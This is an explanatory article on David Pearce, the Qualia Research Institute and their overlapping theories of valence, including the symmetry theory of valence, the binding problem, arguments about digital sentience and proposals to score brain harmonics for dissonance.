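# David Pearce and the Qualia Research Institute on valence, consciousness and AI

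## Who Pearce and the Qualia Research Institute are, and how they have worked together

David Pearce, born in 1959, is a British philosopher who argues that humanity should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient creatures. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) is a small American nonprofit whose researchers want to describe conscious experience mathematically, particularly what makes an experience pleasant or painful. Pearce has advised the institute since January 2021, and Andrés Gómez Emilsson, one of its founders, was already calling him a friend and colleague nearly five years earlier. Their ideas overlap a good deal and appear on the same blog and in the same podcast series, so readers can easily credit Pearce with other people's theories.

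### Pearce and the abolition of suffering

Pearce grew up in a vegetarian family in a Surrey village and won a scholarship to Oxford, but never finished his degree. In Sosis and Pearce's *What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?* (2022), an interview about his life, he traced his main idea to his mid-teens, when he read about the brain's "pleasure centres". An animal that can stimulate these centres through an electrode keeps doing so, and the effect does not fade with use. This made permanent happiness look biologically possible. But a creature in unvarying bliss has no reason to take its hand off a hot stove, so Pearce concluded that any workable scheme had to preserve what he calls information-sensitivity, meaning that feelings must still rise and fall with events.

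His solution is gradients of bliss. Minds would still feel better or worse as things went better or worse, but even their worst moments would be pleasant. Pearce (2019), in *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, illustrates this with a schematic scale. If human feeling now runs from −10 to +10, with zero as neutral, a later civilisation's might run from +70 to +100.

Pearce looks to biology because he doubts that social progress can make people lastingly happier. People tend to drift back to a personal set-point of mood after good or bad fortune, a pattern known as the hedonic treadmill. In Qualia Computing's *David Pearce in SF* (2018), Gómez Emilsson recorded Pearce's prediction that, without genetic change, people 500 years from now will have nanotechnology, perfect democracy and colonies in space, and will still be wondering why they are miserable.

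Pearce self-published the argument on the web in 1995 as *The Hedonistic Imperative*. He wrote it in about six weeks, after the drug selegiline had lifted his long depression. The manifesto covers all sentient life, including wild animals, and he has since added tools that did not exist when he wrote it, such as gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population faster than by ordinary inheritance). Nick Bostrom, then a postgraduate and later a leading writer on existential risk, was an early reader and emailed him objections. According to the EA Forum, the two founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998.

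Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human beings, and Pearce sums up their goals as three "supers": superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness. He puts superhappiness first, though he says it has been the least popular of the three.

### The institute and its vocabulary

QRI grew out of two blogs. Gómez Emilsson, who has a master's degree in computational psychology from Stanford and co-founded the Stanford Transhumanist Association, wrote *Qualia Computing*. Michael Johnson wrote *Opentheory*, where in 2016 he published *Principia Qualia*, a short book proposing a research programme on consciousness. Romeo Stevens joined them in 2017, and the three incorporated QRI in December 2018, according to Zuckerman (2021), in *Qualia Research Institute*, a history and plan by the man who had just become its executive director. (QRI's own wiki names only Gómez Emilsson and Johnson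 as founders.)

By January 2021 QRI had spent about $125,000 in all, on one full-time salary, one part-time salary, interns' stipends, equipment, software and travel. It was then trying to raise $1.5 million. Zuckerman described a "valence meter", an instrument that would measure how good or bad someone feels, as one of the institute's guiding goals. QRI planned to devise theories of valence that would hold for any kind of brain, test them with the methods of neuroscience, and build non-invasive devices that improve how people feel.

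*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how coffee smells to the person drinking it, which a complete list of the coffee's chemical compounds would leave out. *Valence* is how good or bad an experience feels. In Qualia Computing's *Qualia Formalism in the Water Supply* (2018), Gómez Emilsson illustrated this with ice cream, arguing that people really like the pleasant state it triggers rather than the ice cream itself.

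*Valence realism* is the view that there is a fact about how good or bad an experience feels, whatever the person says or prefers. A patient may bravely tell the dentist that a tooth barely hurts, but a valence realist holds that there is still a right answer about how much it hurts. The Qualia Research Institute's *PrincipiaQualia* quotes Johnson's book, which describes valence as a measurable "crisp phenomenon" of conscious states. If there were no fact about how good or bad an experience feels, a valence meter would have nothing to measure.

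*Qualia formalism* is the broader claim that every conscious experience has a corresponding mathematical object whose structure matches it exactly. For example, three numbers on a computer's colour picker specify a shade, and shades with similar numbers mostly look alike. A formalist expects a whole moment of experience, with its sights, sounds and mood together, to have a similar but vastly larger description. Johnson took this goal from integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's mathematical theory of consciousness, but did not accept Tononi's particular mathematics. The claim remains unproven. Gómez Emilsson compared consciousness to electromagnetism, where lightning and magnets turned out to obey one set of equations, and he granted that opponents compare it to the "life force", which biologists looked for and never found.

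QRI rejects *functionalism*, the view that a mind consists in what a system computes, whatever the system is made of. The cognitive scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be described: what it does, the procedure it follows, and what it is made of. Gómez Emilsson explained these levels using an abacus in the Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019). An abacus does arithmetic, follows rules for moving beads, and is made of wood and wire. Functionalists place consciousness at the level of procedure, so a computer running the same procedure as a brain would have the same experiences. QRI places it at the level of physical construction. Pearce also denies that a digital computer could have a mind by running the right program, for his own reasons, which he worked out well before QRI existed.

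The institute and Pearce therefore have related goals. Pearce hopes to remove the biological basis of suffering, which requires finding out what that basis is. In 2019 he spoke of "decrypting the physical signature of pain, pleasure" and the mechanisms of the hedonic treadmill. QRI's researchers also start from valence. Johnson told the Future of Life Institute that they did so partly for ethical reasons and partly because it was "literally the easiest place to start reverse engineering".

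Pearce and the institute differ over how much theory is needed to end suffering. Zuckerman wrote that until people can talk about happiness and suffering objectively they will be "standing in murky water". Pearce thinks the abolition of suffering can go ahead without a deep theory of consciousness. He has worried for years that his own theory distracts from his main message, "Bentham + biotech", and during the 2018 visit he said he felt guilty for talking about it so much.

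### The record of their contact

It is unclear when Pearce and Gómez Emilsson first met, but it was probably at Stanford. Pearce spoke to the Stanford Transhumanist Association on 1 December 2011 and at Stanford twice more in the autumn of 2013, according to *Talks on the Abolition of Suffering*, a list he keeps on his website, which does not name Gómez Emilsson. A footnote to an essay that Gómez Emilsson published in 2026 refers to an interview in a San Francisco hotel in 2013, when he was a senior at Stanford, but does not make clear whom he interviewed.

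The same list includes a talk Pearce gave in April 2010 at the consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, in which he argued that no classical computer can bind separate sensations into one unified experience. He gave it six years before *Principia Qualia* was published and eight years before QRI was founded, so his position on this subject did not come from the institute.

The friendship was public by 2016, when Pearce persuaded Gómez Emilsson to come with him to that year's Tucson conference. Pearce presented a later version of the same argument there, and Qualia Computing's *Schrödinger's Neurons* (2016) reproduces the abstract. In his report on the trip (Qualia Computing, 2016), Gómez Emilsson wrote that he drew heavily on Pearce's philosophy, that they agreed about treating suffering as an emergency for biotechnology to solve, and that they had "substantially similar views about consciousness".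 This is good evidence of Pearce's influence because Gómez Emilsson reported it himself.

An index of the blog Qualia Computing from 2014 to 2020 supports his account. It lists 236 posts, 97 of them quotations or transcripts, and Gómez Emilsson noted there that Pearce was "by far" the most quoted person. Gómez Emilsson has continued to republish Pearce's writing. One later post, *David Pearce on the Long-Term Future of Consciousness*, is an excerpt from a 2008 diary with Gómez Emilsson's comments in brackets. In it Pearce likened people who dismiss drug-induced states of mind to the cardinals who would not look through Galileo's telescope. Zuckerman used the same comparison in 2021 to defend QRI's interest in such states. The comparison is common, so the overlap is only weak evidence of Pearce's influence.

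Pearce was in San Francisco from 24 September to 4 October 2018, about two months before QRI was incorporated. Gómez Emilsson helped organise some of his events, which included a talk at the Foresight Institute.

Pearce and QRI members then appeared on a podcast series about AI alignment, hosted by Lucas Perry for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The episodes are often confused. The episode that presents QRI's theories, including symmetry theory, is "On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning" (23 May 2019), whose guests were Johnson and Gómez Emilsson, not Pearce. Pearce and Gómez Emilsson appeared together in *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (16 January 2020), which is mainly about personal identity. Pearce returned in June 2020 with the musician Sam Barker and without anyone from QRI.

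The January 2020 episode is the best direct evidence that Pearce and Gómez Emilsson share premises, since each spoke for the other in his presence. Gómez Emilsson said that they both think unified experience is computationally useful, which would explain why it evolved. Pearce then described "the perspective that Andrés and I are articulating", namely that phenomenal binding, the joining of many simultaneous sensations into one experience, makes biological minds special. Both think binding needs a physical explanation, but Pearce looks to quantum superpositions in neurons, while QRI looks mainly to the brain's electromagnetic field.

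A year later, Pearce formally became an adviser to QRI. *Welcoming QRI's Board of Advisors* (Dion, 2021), published on 27 January 2021, announced five advisers: Pearce, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the psychedelics researcher Robin Carhart-Harris, the blogger Scott Alexander, and Shamil Chandaria, an adviser to DeepMind. A seat on the board is little evidence that an adviser, whether Zaremba or Pearce, shares QRI's doctrines, such as the view that pleasure is a kind of symmetry. Pearce also sits on the advisory boards of the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering.

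Pearce and Gómez Emilsson have kept talking, and on 7 September 2022 QRI posted a long conversation between them on YouTube. Qualia Research Institute's *David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson chat about the nature of reality* (2022) ranges from the early days of Pearce's website to anaesthesia and field theories of consciousness. In May 2026 Pearce spoke for an hour to a group of eight at a retreat in Tepoztlán, Mexico, mostly about why anything exists. Gómez Emilsson (2026) reconstructed the session in *Pearce in Tepoztlán* from a transcript with the help of an AI model, so its paraphrases of Pearce need some care. The account is warm but does not simply defer to Pearce. Gómez Emilsson gave perhaps a thirty percent chance to Pearce's conjecture that everything in existence, qualia included, cancels out to zero.

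They also disagree about drugs, at least over timing. QRI treats psychedelic states as essential data. Pearce explored them when he was young and thinks they reveal a great deal. But in Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview marking the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary, he discouraged people from taking psychedelics until biotechnology has made the mind safe from bad trips. In the same answer he called Gómez Emilsson "my friend" and a "shining example" of someone who can describe such experiences lucidly.

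### Who wrote the theories

Pearce did not write any of the three academic papers that the Qualia Research Institute lists on its wiki page. They are by Gómez Emilsson and Chris Percy, a consulting researcher. There is no known joint research paper by Pearce and Gómez Emilsson, although the wiki's list is not a full bibliography.

Johnson proposed the symmetry theory of valence in *Principia Qualia*, and Gómez Emilsson has developed it since. It is the hypothesis that an experience is pleasant to the degree that the mathematical object representing it is symmetrical. Pearce's friendship with Gómez Emilsson is no evidence that Pearce accepts the theory. In the 2025 interview, Pearce discussed pleasure and pain at length without mentioning it. The essay from Tepoztlán does mention it, but in the closing section, where Gómez Emilsson gives his own reflections on the visit.

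One of Pearce's remarks even seems to conflict with the theory. He told Joy that minds capable of pleasure and pain are possible only because of special properties of carbon and liquid water, and that an inorganic mind, if one could exist, would probably lack a pleasure-pain axis. Johnson's hypothesis applies to any conscious system, whatever its chemistry. The two positions are compatible if inorganic minds have only neutral experiences, but anyone who held both would need to explain why that is so.

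Johnson is no longer at QRI. He was its executive director in 2019 and had handed that post to Zuckerman by January 2021, when Johnson (2021) wrote in *Introducing Andrew Zuckerman, QRI's New Executive Director* that the change would free him for "deep work". He left QRI between then and June 2023, when he published a shortened and updated statement of the symmetry theory. Gómez-Emilsson is the institute's director of research.

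## Theoretical arguments about pleasure and the unity of experience

### Johnson's argument for symmetry

Johnson was dissatisfied with how neuroscientists explain pleasure. Many of them explain good and bad feelings by their effects on behaviour, saying that pleasure keeps an animal doing what it is doing and pain makes it stop. But an addict can crave a drug he hardly enjoys any more, and an advanced meditator can enjoy a state without craving anything. The brain's pleasure centres don't explain pleasure either, because activity in them isn't always pleasant and some regions contribute to both pleasure and pain. In a passage that the Qualia Research Institute quotes, Johnson wrote that "we don't have a clue" what makes a region a pleasure centre. He wanted an answer that resembled an equation and applied to any conscious system.

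His premises include qualia formalism, valence realism and qualia structuralism. Qualia structuralism is the premise that the mathematical object matching an experience has a rich internal structure, as a network or a geometrical shape does. If the object matches the experience exactly, any clear distinction between experiences corresponds to a distinction between their mathematical objects. Valence is a real feature of experience, so some feature of the object must correspond to it.

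To identify the feature, Johnson sorts the properties of experience by four contrasts. A property can be local, like a patch of green in one corner of the visual field, or global, like a misery that affects the whole experience. It can also be simple or complex, atomic or composite, and intuitively important or trivial. He judges valence to be global, simple, atomic and important, and looks for a mathematical property with the same profile. Symmetry seems to fit, because it belongs to an object as a whole and physicists rely on it heavily.

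This is the weakest step. The premises imply that something in the object corresponds to valence, but not that what feels simple to a person will be mathematically simple. Other properties, such as the object's number of dimensions, are also simple facts about the whole object. At best, the argument makes symmetry a reasonable candidate.

Johnson also looks for support in things that feel better or worse than we would expect from evolution. Natural selection should have made things pleasant roughly to the extent that seeking them helped our ancestors reproduce, so the exceptions may reveal how valence works. His pleasant examples are music and abstract mathematics. Gómez Emilsson gave the Future of Life Institute an unpleasant one, the screech of San Francisco's commuter trains, which is outside the range of the human voice and was never heard by our ancestors. A sceptic can answer that the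 screech accidentally triggers mechanisms that evolved to detect other alarming sounds. The examples suggest that patterns affect how people feel, but they don't suggest that symmetry is the pattern responsible.

### What the theory means by symmetry

A symmetry of an object is a change that leaves it exactly as it was. A square has eight. Four are rotations, through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees (a rotation of 0 degrees counts, though it does nothing). The other four are reflections, two in the lines through the midpoints of opposite sides and two in the diagonals. An oblong rectangle has only four symmetries, because quarter-turns and diagonal reflections change its orientation. An object's symmetries make up its symmetry group, and Johnson takes the size of this group as the standard measure of symmetry.

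QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the link between an experience's pleasantness and the symmetry of its mathematical object as a law of nature for every conscious system. In the paper's notation, *D* is the set of all possible recordings of brain activity, and *S* is the set of all possible moments of experience, each one a mathematical object. A complete science of consciousness would include a function *C*: *D* → *S*, which turns a recording into the matching object, and an interpreter *I*, which extracts the object's properties. According to the symmetry theory, the valence extracted by *I* corresponds to the object's symmetry.

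The symmetry is in the representation of the experience, not in the thing a person perceives. Johnson told the Future of Life Institute that the harmony that counts is "the stuff that happens inside our brains". A rich meal is not symmetrical, but on this theory the nervous system responds to it by making experience more symmetrical. People also tire of looking at symmetrical buildings such as cathedrals. In *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, Gómez-Emilsson (2020) calls boredom an "anti symmetry mechanism" by which the brain adds dissonance once it has nothing left to learn from the building, to make the person move on.

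This deals with some naive counterexamples, but it also weakens some of the evidence for the theory. QRI cites people's fondness for symmetrical faces and buildings as support, on the grounds that symmetrical inputs tend to produce symmetrical experiences. If enjoying a symmetrical cathedral counts for the theory but tiring of it doesn't count against it, neither is much evidence until someone can measure the symmetry of the experience itself.

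Unpleasant experience raises a further difficulty. Johnson matches pleasant states to symmetry (a major chord), unpleasant states to antisymmetry (nails on a chalkboard) and neutral states to asymmetry (white noise). Gómez-Emilsson expects some of the worst experiences to be nearly symmetrical, like a regular lattice with a few faults. But one misplaced point can destroy every symmetry of a lattice except the trivial one, which leaves every point where it is. The lattice would then have a symmetry group of the same size as random noise, although the lattice is supposed to be agony and the noise neutral.

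Johnson's suggested substitute, compressibility, has the opposite problem. A repeating pattern is compressible because it can be described by one tile and an instruction to repeat it. A slightly faulty lattice is almost as compressible as a perfect one, so agony would score almost the same as bliss. The theory therefore needs a separate measure of dissonance. For human brains, Gómez Emilsson proposes adding up the dissonance between each pair of brain harmonics, much as one can for the notes of a musical chord. This proxy applies to only one kind of brain, while the theory is meant to cover every possible mind.

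### Conceptual objections

The most basic objection is that nobody has the function *C* or the set *S*. Nobody can say which mathematical object represents the taste of a peach, let alone count its symmetries. Johnson concedes much of this, writing in his 2023 restatement that exact calculation may be out of reach for the foreseeable future because "we don't have examples to work from". He also can't skip the missing steps and look for symmetry in ordinary matter, because crystals are among the most symmetrical forms of matter and hardly anyone thinks they feel pleasure.

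The amount of symmetry also depends on how one represents a thing. A circle plotted with its width in centimetres and its height in inches becomes an ellipse, which contains the same information but has only four symmetries instead of infinitely many. QRI acknowledges that for any pair of *C* and *I*, infinitely many other pairs yield the same interpretation from different objects. Johnson answers that once scientists know which physical stuff is conscious and where its boundaries lie, the right object may be the physical description of that stuff. Until then QRI would favour the transformation with the shortest description, and it expects plausible candidates to agree roughly about symmetry, although the circle example is a reason to doubt that they will.

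Another problem for the symmetry theory is that it implies a nearly empty mind should be in ecstasy, since a featureless grey field looks the same however one shifts or turns it. A defender can reply that the comparison should be between states at equal degrees of consciousness. Dreamless sleep would then not count as more pleasant than falling in love, because it contains no experience. This reply is fair, but it requires a measure of how conscious a state is, which the symmetry theory lacks. Gómez-Emilsson partly accepts the conclusion about empty minds anyway. He expects the most pleasant experiences, such as the jhanas (the deep absorptions of Buddhist meditation), to contain close to zero information.

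Pearce's gradients of bliss work only if very happy minds still take in information. But Gómez-Emilsson expects the information in an experience to limit how good or bad it can feel. If he is right, the happiest states on Pearce's scale might be open only to minds that know very little about their surroundings.

Another objection is that symmetry might accompany pleasure in humans but not in every conscious being. Human valence could come from a mix of brain mechanisms. Even if people's brains did become more symmetrical whenever they felt good, an engineer might build a conscious machine that pursues goals and learns from rewards without any such property. QRI's researchers can reply that liking, wanting and learning can occur separately, so a machine might learn from rewards without enjoying them. The objector would have to show that the machine feels pleasure. But QRI can't show that it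 doesn't, so the two sides would still disagree about whether performing the right functions is enough for feeling.

### Pearce on why pleasure matters

Pearce holds that we know the value of pleasure and pain directly, by feeling them, so a person in agony needs no argument that agony is bad. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, his colleague Gómez Emilsson said he would go with Pearce's view that such properties are "self intimating". Johnson, another colleague, credited Pearce with the idea that valence discloses "the utility function of the universe".

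This is a claim about why pleasure matters, whereas the symmetry theory is about what pleasure is. Someone could accept either and reject the other. Johnson distinguished the two, saying that people can accept that valence is real without accepting a duty to maximise it. No statement by Pearce for or against the symmetry theory has turned up, though one may exist in his thirty years of online writing.

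A functionalist can object that pain seems bad in itself only because the brain contains a learning system that rates it as bad. Gómez Emilsson answered with the example of a student who believes she wants her degree. If she were given an opioid-blocking drug on graduation day, he argued, the day would feel meaningless, so what she really wanted was the pleasant feeling. He offered this as an aid to intuition, not as an experiment. Even if the drug had the effect he expects, that would show that people mistake the source of their enjoyment, not that enjoyment has value from any point of view but theirs.

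### Why separate parts might not add up to one experience

Someone watching a red ball roll past sees one thing, though different groups of nerve cells handle its colour, edges and movement. Pearce thinks this should be impossible if the brain is, as usually pictured, a collection of some 86 billion cells, each enclosed in its own membrane. Even if every cell had a tiny speck of experience, there would be 86 billion separate specks and nothing that saw the ball. Similarly, a hundred people who each hear one note of a tune don't together form a listener who hears the tune, even if they pass messages to one another. Pearce asked the Future of Life Institute's listeners why people aren't just "micro-experiential zombies".

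The puzzle matters to Pearce because he is a physicalist. If physics describes everything, some physical thing should have the same structure as a person's experience, but brain scans show only scattered processors. The philosopher David Chalmers treats this mismatch as a reason to believe mind and matter are distinct. Pearce instead doubts that nerve cells are as separate as they look.

He also points to disorders in which binding partly fails. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see movement. These cases show how useful binding is, but not that wiring can't produce it. Both conditions can follow damage to particular areas of the brain, so ordinary circuitry must play some part in binding.

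Gómez Emilsson approaches the same puzzle by asking what sets the boundaries of an experience. He wants a physical explanation for why the neurons in one skull contribute to a single experience while neurons in two neighbouring skulls do not. When the podcast's host suggested that the unity of experience might be an illusion, he replied that people can be wrong about what an experience is about but not about how it presents itself. He argued that anyone who watches two spots in the visual field at once has direct evidence of unity. An opponent will deny that this is direct evidence, because a brain could produce a firm judgement that everything is present together even if the processing behind it was scattered and staggered in time.

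Pearce and Gómez Emilsson extend the argument to digital computers. In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, an interview by Magnus Vinding, Pearce's premise is that ones, zeros and logic gates have no experience. A digital computer would then be a zombie, with no experience at all. Even if each gate had a speck of experience, the specks would be as separate as the nerve cells were. A better program would only change which gates switch and in what order, and no single step would contain the others. So the machine would not be a subject of experience, however intelligent it became. This conclusion depends on the same premise as before, that causal connections between parts, however elaborate, never unify them.

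### Non-materialist physicalism

Pearce means his talk of specks of experience literally. Physicists' equations describe how an electron behaves, but not what it is apart from its behaviour. Pearce points out that nobody has discovered that the underlying stuff is unconscious, though most people assume it is. The only part of the world that people know from the inside is their own mind, and that part is experience. Following Schopenhauer, he suggests that the rest of the world may be experience too. This view is *non-materialist physicalism*, a name he credits to the philosopher Grover Maxwell.

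The view is a form of idealism, but it does not hold that stars depend on anyone looking at them. Qualia Computing's *Some Definitions* (2015) distinguishes it on this point from Bishop Berkeley's idealism, in which only the contents of minds exist. Pearce proposes that experience is what the equations of physics describe, rather than an extra ingredient attached to matter.

If Pearce is right, nobody has to explain how unconscious matter produces feeling, because there is no unconscious matter. People's ability to talk about their feelings would also be less mysterious, since feelings would have whatever effects physical events have. The binding problem becomes more pressing, though, because something must still join the separate specks of experience into a unified whole. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce therefore pairs the idea with a second hypothesis, that neurons do not behave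 as classical objects.

Pearce holds this view tentatively. In 2020 he called it "mind-bogglingly implausible" to anyone raised on materialism, and said he was agnostic about whether the world outside the mind is experiential. He was fairly confident only that each person lives inside a simulation of the world run by the brain. Gómez Emilsson sounded more committed, and said he took very seriously the idea that a single atom contains fleeting, dim experience. Johnson prefers *dual-aspect monism*, in which the physical world and experience are two projections of one underlying thing. The argument against digital minds does not depend on which of these views is right, since Pearce assumes in making it that logic gates feel nothing.

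### Superpositions and closed regions

Pearce proposes quantum superposition as the binding mechanism. In quantum mechanics a system can be in a combination of several states at once, and physicists treat the combination as a single state, not as a collection. If the neurons that register the ball's redness, roundness and movement were together in a superposition, they would form one physical thing that matches the one experience. The obvious problem is duration, because physicists calculate that contact with the surroundings destroys such states in the brain within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). Pearce accepts the figure and infers that experience itself must be that fine-grained in time. He thinks an interference experiment could test this.

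Gómez Emilsson draws on topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which properties of a shape survive stretching and bending. If you twist the ends of a long balloon in opposite directions, the middle narrows to a point and one surface becomes two segments. He suggests that physical fields divide into self-contained regions in a similar way, and that each region may be a separate subject. In 2020 he described these regions as parts of the quantum wave function, though QRI focuses mainly on the brain's electromagnetic field.

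He uses the molecule to explain how such a region could matter. Diagrams that show only which atom bonds to which give wrong predictions about which molecules are possible, so chemists have to consider all the electrons and nuclei together. This requires no new law of physics, but the whole molecule is the right unit for working out what happens. He thinks a moment of experience is a unit in the same sense.

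A superposition is by nature a single state, as Pearce's account requires, but it would have to link the right features across many neurons, and nobody has shown that any does. A closed region, by contrast, has a definite edge, so it could explain why two people's experiences stay separate. It doesn't obviously explain why everything inside the edge should be felt together, because the field still has different values at different points, much as the separate cells did. Computer chips have fields too. On Gómez Emilsson's account, these might form closed regions of their own, but their shape would depend on the hardware, so the program would still not be the subject.

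### The dispute with functionalists

Functionalists reply that the brain binds colour to movement by processing them together, so that a person can remember the red rolling ball, describe it and catch it. They see nothing further to explain, and no more need for a single quantum state than in explaining the unity of a hurricane. They can also argue that their view is simpler, because QRI adds a special property to the world where computation might be enough. Gómez Emilsson attributed one version of this reply to the essayist Brian Tomasik, who he said holds that kinds of consciousness are kinds of computation. On this view, the three-dimensional structure of colour experience, for example, might simply be the structure of an algorithm.

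QRI's main counterargument is that there is no objective fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. Johnson gave the example of shaking a bag of popcorn, which sends billions of particles through a long series of states. Someone with a sufficiently ingenious key could match those states one by one to the steps of any computation, including a simulation of a brain in agony. Johnson asked whether shaking the bag tortures someone, and argued that functionalists have no objective way to say no.

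The standard reply is that the key, rather than the popcorn, supplies all of the computation. A real computer would also have responded correctly to other inputs, whereas the popcorn would not. Gómez Emilsson anticipated this reply with a thought experiment about a machine built to run the same algorithms as the brain of someone enjoying an ice cream. Suppose that, at that moment, the only thing happening in the machine is a metal ball rolling down a straight track. Removing most of the other parts would not affect the ball. If the missing parts matter because of what they would have done in other circumstances, functionalists must say where the machine ends, and he thinks any boundary they draw will be arbitrary.

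This difficulty is real, but smaller than the popcorn example suggests. Functionalists can rule out the popcorn by requiring reasonably simple keys, though borderline cases remain. QRI is poorly placed to object to this requirement, because it also relies on simplicity when it picks out the mathematical object for an experience by the shortest transformation. It can still argue that consciousness can't have borderline cases, since either someone is in pain or no one is. That argument won't persuade a functionalist who doubts that consciousness has such sharp boundaries.

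Functionalists also object that if consciousness depends on what a brain is made of, and the algorithm alone determines what people say, then consciousness has no influence on what people say about it. Johnson answered by comparing two computers that use water. In the first, full and empty buckets stand for ones and zeros, and it makes no difference that they hold water. The second computes by adding waves together in vessels of different shapes, so the behaviour of water determines which calculations are easy. He and Gómez Emilsson think the brain resembles the second computer, with consciousness making some computations more efficient. This gives consciousness a role in behaviour, but it also implies that there is some task at which a machine without bound experience does worse than a brain, or needs more resources to do as well.

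## What measurements and observed AI systems show

Testing the symmetry theory of valence requires a way to turn a brain recording into a score for pleasantness. QRI's most detailed proposal uses brain harmonics, patterns of activity that the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy and her colleagues compute from a brain's wiring.

### Splitting brain activity into harmonics

A guitar string vibrates in several patterns at once. The whole string swings as a single arc, its two halves swing in opposite directions, and so on. The string's shape at any instant is a weighted sum of these patterns. In *Human brain networks function in connectome-specific harmonic waves*, Atasoy, Donnelly and Pearson (2016) computed the equivalent patterns for the brains of ten people.

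They mapped the folded surface of each person's cortex with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and traced the long fibres between distant regions with a related technique. From each brain's resulting network of points and links, they calculated a matrix called the graph Laplacian, which compares the activity at each point with the activity at neighbouring points. The brain harmonics are the patterns *ψ* that this matrix, *L*, rescales by a number *λ* without changing their shape (*Lψ* = *λψ*). Patterns with a small *λ* are broad, with large areas of cortex rising or falling together, while those with a large *λ* are finely divided.

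Atasoy and colleagues compared the harmonics with seven networks of brain regions that tend to be active together at rest. The best known of these, the default mode network, matched around the ninth harmonic. As a control, they shuffled each person's long-range connections 2,000 times and recalculated the harmonics. In all ten people, the original harmonics matched significantly better than those from the shuffled connections.

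Only that match tells us anything about how the brain works, because harmonics can add up to any pattern, so researchers could split any brain activity into them. The harmonics' exact shapes are also uncertain. Naze, Proix and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Robustness of connectome harmonics to local gray matter and long-range white matter* that it was still unclear how the brain's wiring determines these shapes.

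Other researchers have since used the method. According to *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness*, the mix of harmonics shifts one way when people lose consciousness and the opposite way when they take LSD or ketamine. Harmonics therefore seem to reveal something about a person's state of consciousness, but that is different from measuring how good the person feels.

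### Scoring a brain state for dissonance

Gómez-Emilsson heard Atasoy speak about LSD at a conference in 2017 and thought her harmonics might reveal valence. In *Quantifying Bliss* (2017), he proposed expressing a scan as a mix of harmonics and treating whatever they fail to capture as noise. The next step is to estimate how badly each pair of harmonics clashes (twenty harmonics would make 190 pairs). The total is the state's dissonance, and the remainder counts as consonance.

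The rule for clashing comes from research on hearing. Two pure tones that are close in pitch, but not identical, make a rough, beating sound that listeners rate as unpleasant. In 1994 Sethares, in *Adaptive tunings for musical scales*, fitted a formula to such ratings. For two tones of amplitude 1, the dissonance is

*d* = e^(−3.5*sg*) − e^(−5.75*sg*), with *s* = 0.24 / (0.021*f* + 19),

where *f* is the frequency of the lower tone and *g* is the gap between the tones, both in hertz (vibrations per second).

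If the lower tone is 200 Hz, *s* is 0.24 ÷ 23.2, or about 0.0103. Tones of 200 and 213 Hz are 13 Hz apart, so their dissonance is 0.6246 − 0.4615, or 0.163. Tones of 200 and 300 Hz are 100 Hz apart, so their dissonance is 0.0268 − 0.0026, or 0.024. The first pair is nearly seven times as dissonant as the second. Gómez-Emilsson planned to use a dissonance function from a different paper on hearing, but the principle is the same.

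The assumption is that brain harmonics clash as tones do. The frequencies in the example are rates of vibration in time, but Atasoy and colleagues stress that their harmonics are patterns in space. A harmonic's place in the list depends on how finely it divides the cortex, not on how fast it oscillates. Atasoy's later LSD study, *Connectome-harmonic decomposition of human brain activity reveals dynamical repertoire re-organization under LSD*, pairs each harmonic with its own rate of oscillation only "theoretically". Functional MRI, the kind of scan Gómez-Emilsson wanted to use, can't settle the matter because the blood-oxygen changes it tracks are far too slow to reveal 13 beats a second.

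Even if each brain harmonic has its own frequency, two neighbouring ones may not feel bad together. Close tones sound rough largely because they disturb overlapping parts of the inner ear, which brain harmonics don't pass through. Gómez-Emilsson assumes that the brain has a similar "critical window", within which two harmonics clash.

The score may not measure symmetry either. With pure tones, dissonance keeps falling as the gap widens, so 200 and 307 Hz score slightly better than 200 and 300 Hz, although the second pair has the simple ratio of 2:3. Simple ratios do better only when each note has overtones, as a piano note does. Sethares's dissonance curve for notes with nine such components dips near ratios like 2:3 and 4:5. If each brain harmonic counts as one pure tone, the method would give better scores to harmonics that are far apart, whether or not their frequencies form simple ratios.

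### Predictions and tests of the symmetry theory

Johnson's *Principia Qualia* predicted that pleasant brain states would be more compressible than unpleasant ones. Gómez-Emilsson made more detailed predictions in 2017. He expected drugs to change the three parts of his score as follows.

| Drug | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics | High | High | Low |
| MDMA (ecstasy) | High, at high frequencies | Low | Low |
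| SSRI antidepressants, aspirin, ibuprofen | Reduced | Reduced | Increased |
| Opioids, in euphoric doses | Increased at low frequencies | Reduced | Slightly increased |
| Stimulants | Increased at medium and high frequencies | Little changed | Reduced |

He also predicted that consonance would rise with pleasure, dissonance with distress, and noise with emotional flatness. These predictions are specific enough to test. If people in a scanner felt wonderful while their brain harmonics were highly dissonant, that would be evidence against the scoring method.

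Some of the evidence came before the predictions. Atasoy had already reported that psychedelics put more energy into the harmonics, and Gómez-Emilsson fairly called this a retrodiction. She had also linked good feelings to high-frequency harmonics. He wrote that the symmetry theory could have predicted this too, but that is doubtful, because the theory is about how harmonics fit together, not their frequency. His own table has opioids producing euphoria through low frequencies. According to *A future for neuroscience*, Atasoy explains the psychedelic results differently, attributing them to shifts of power between harmonics and to increased criticality (a balance between order and disorder).

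The compressibility prediction conflicts with some existing data. Gómez-Emilsson acknowledged that other researchers had found more entropy, or disorder, in the brains of people on psychedelics, although many users find the drugs blissful. He answered that a trip can also include intense moments with almost no information. Checking this would require recording those moments separately, since an average over the whole trip would hide them.

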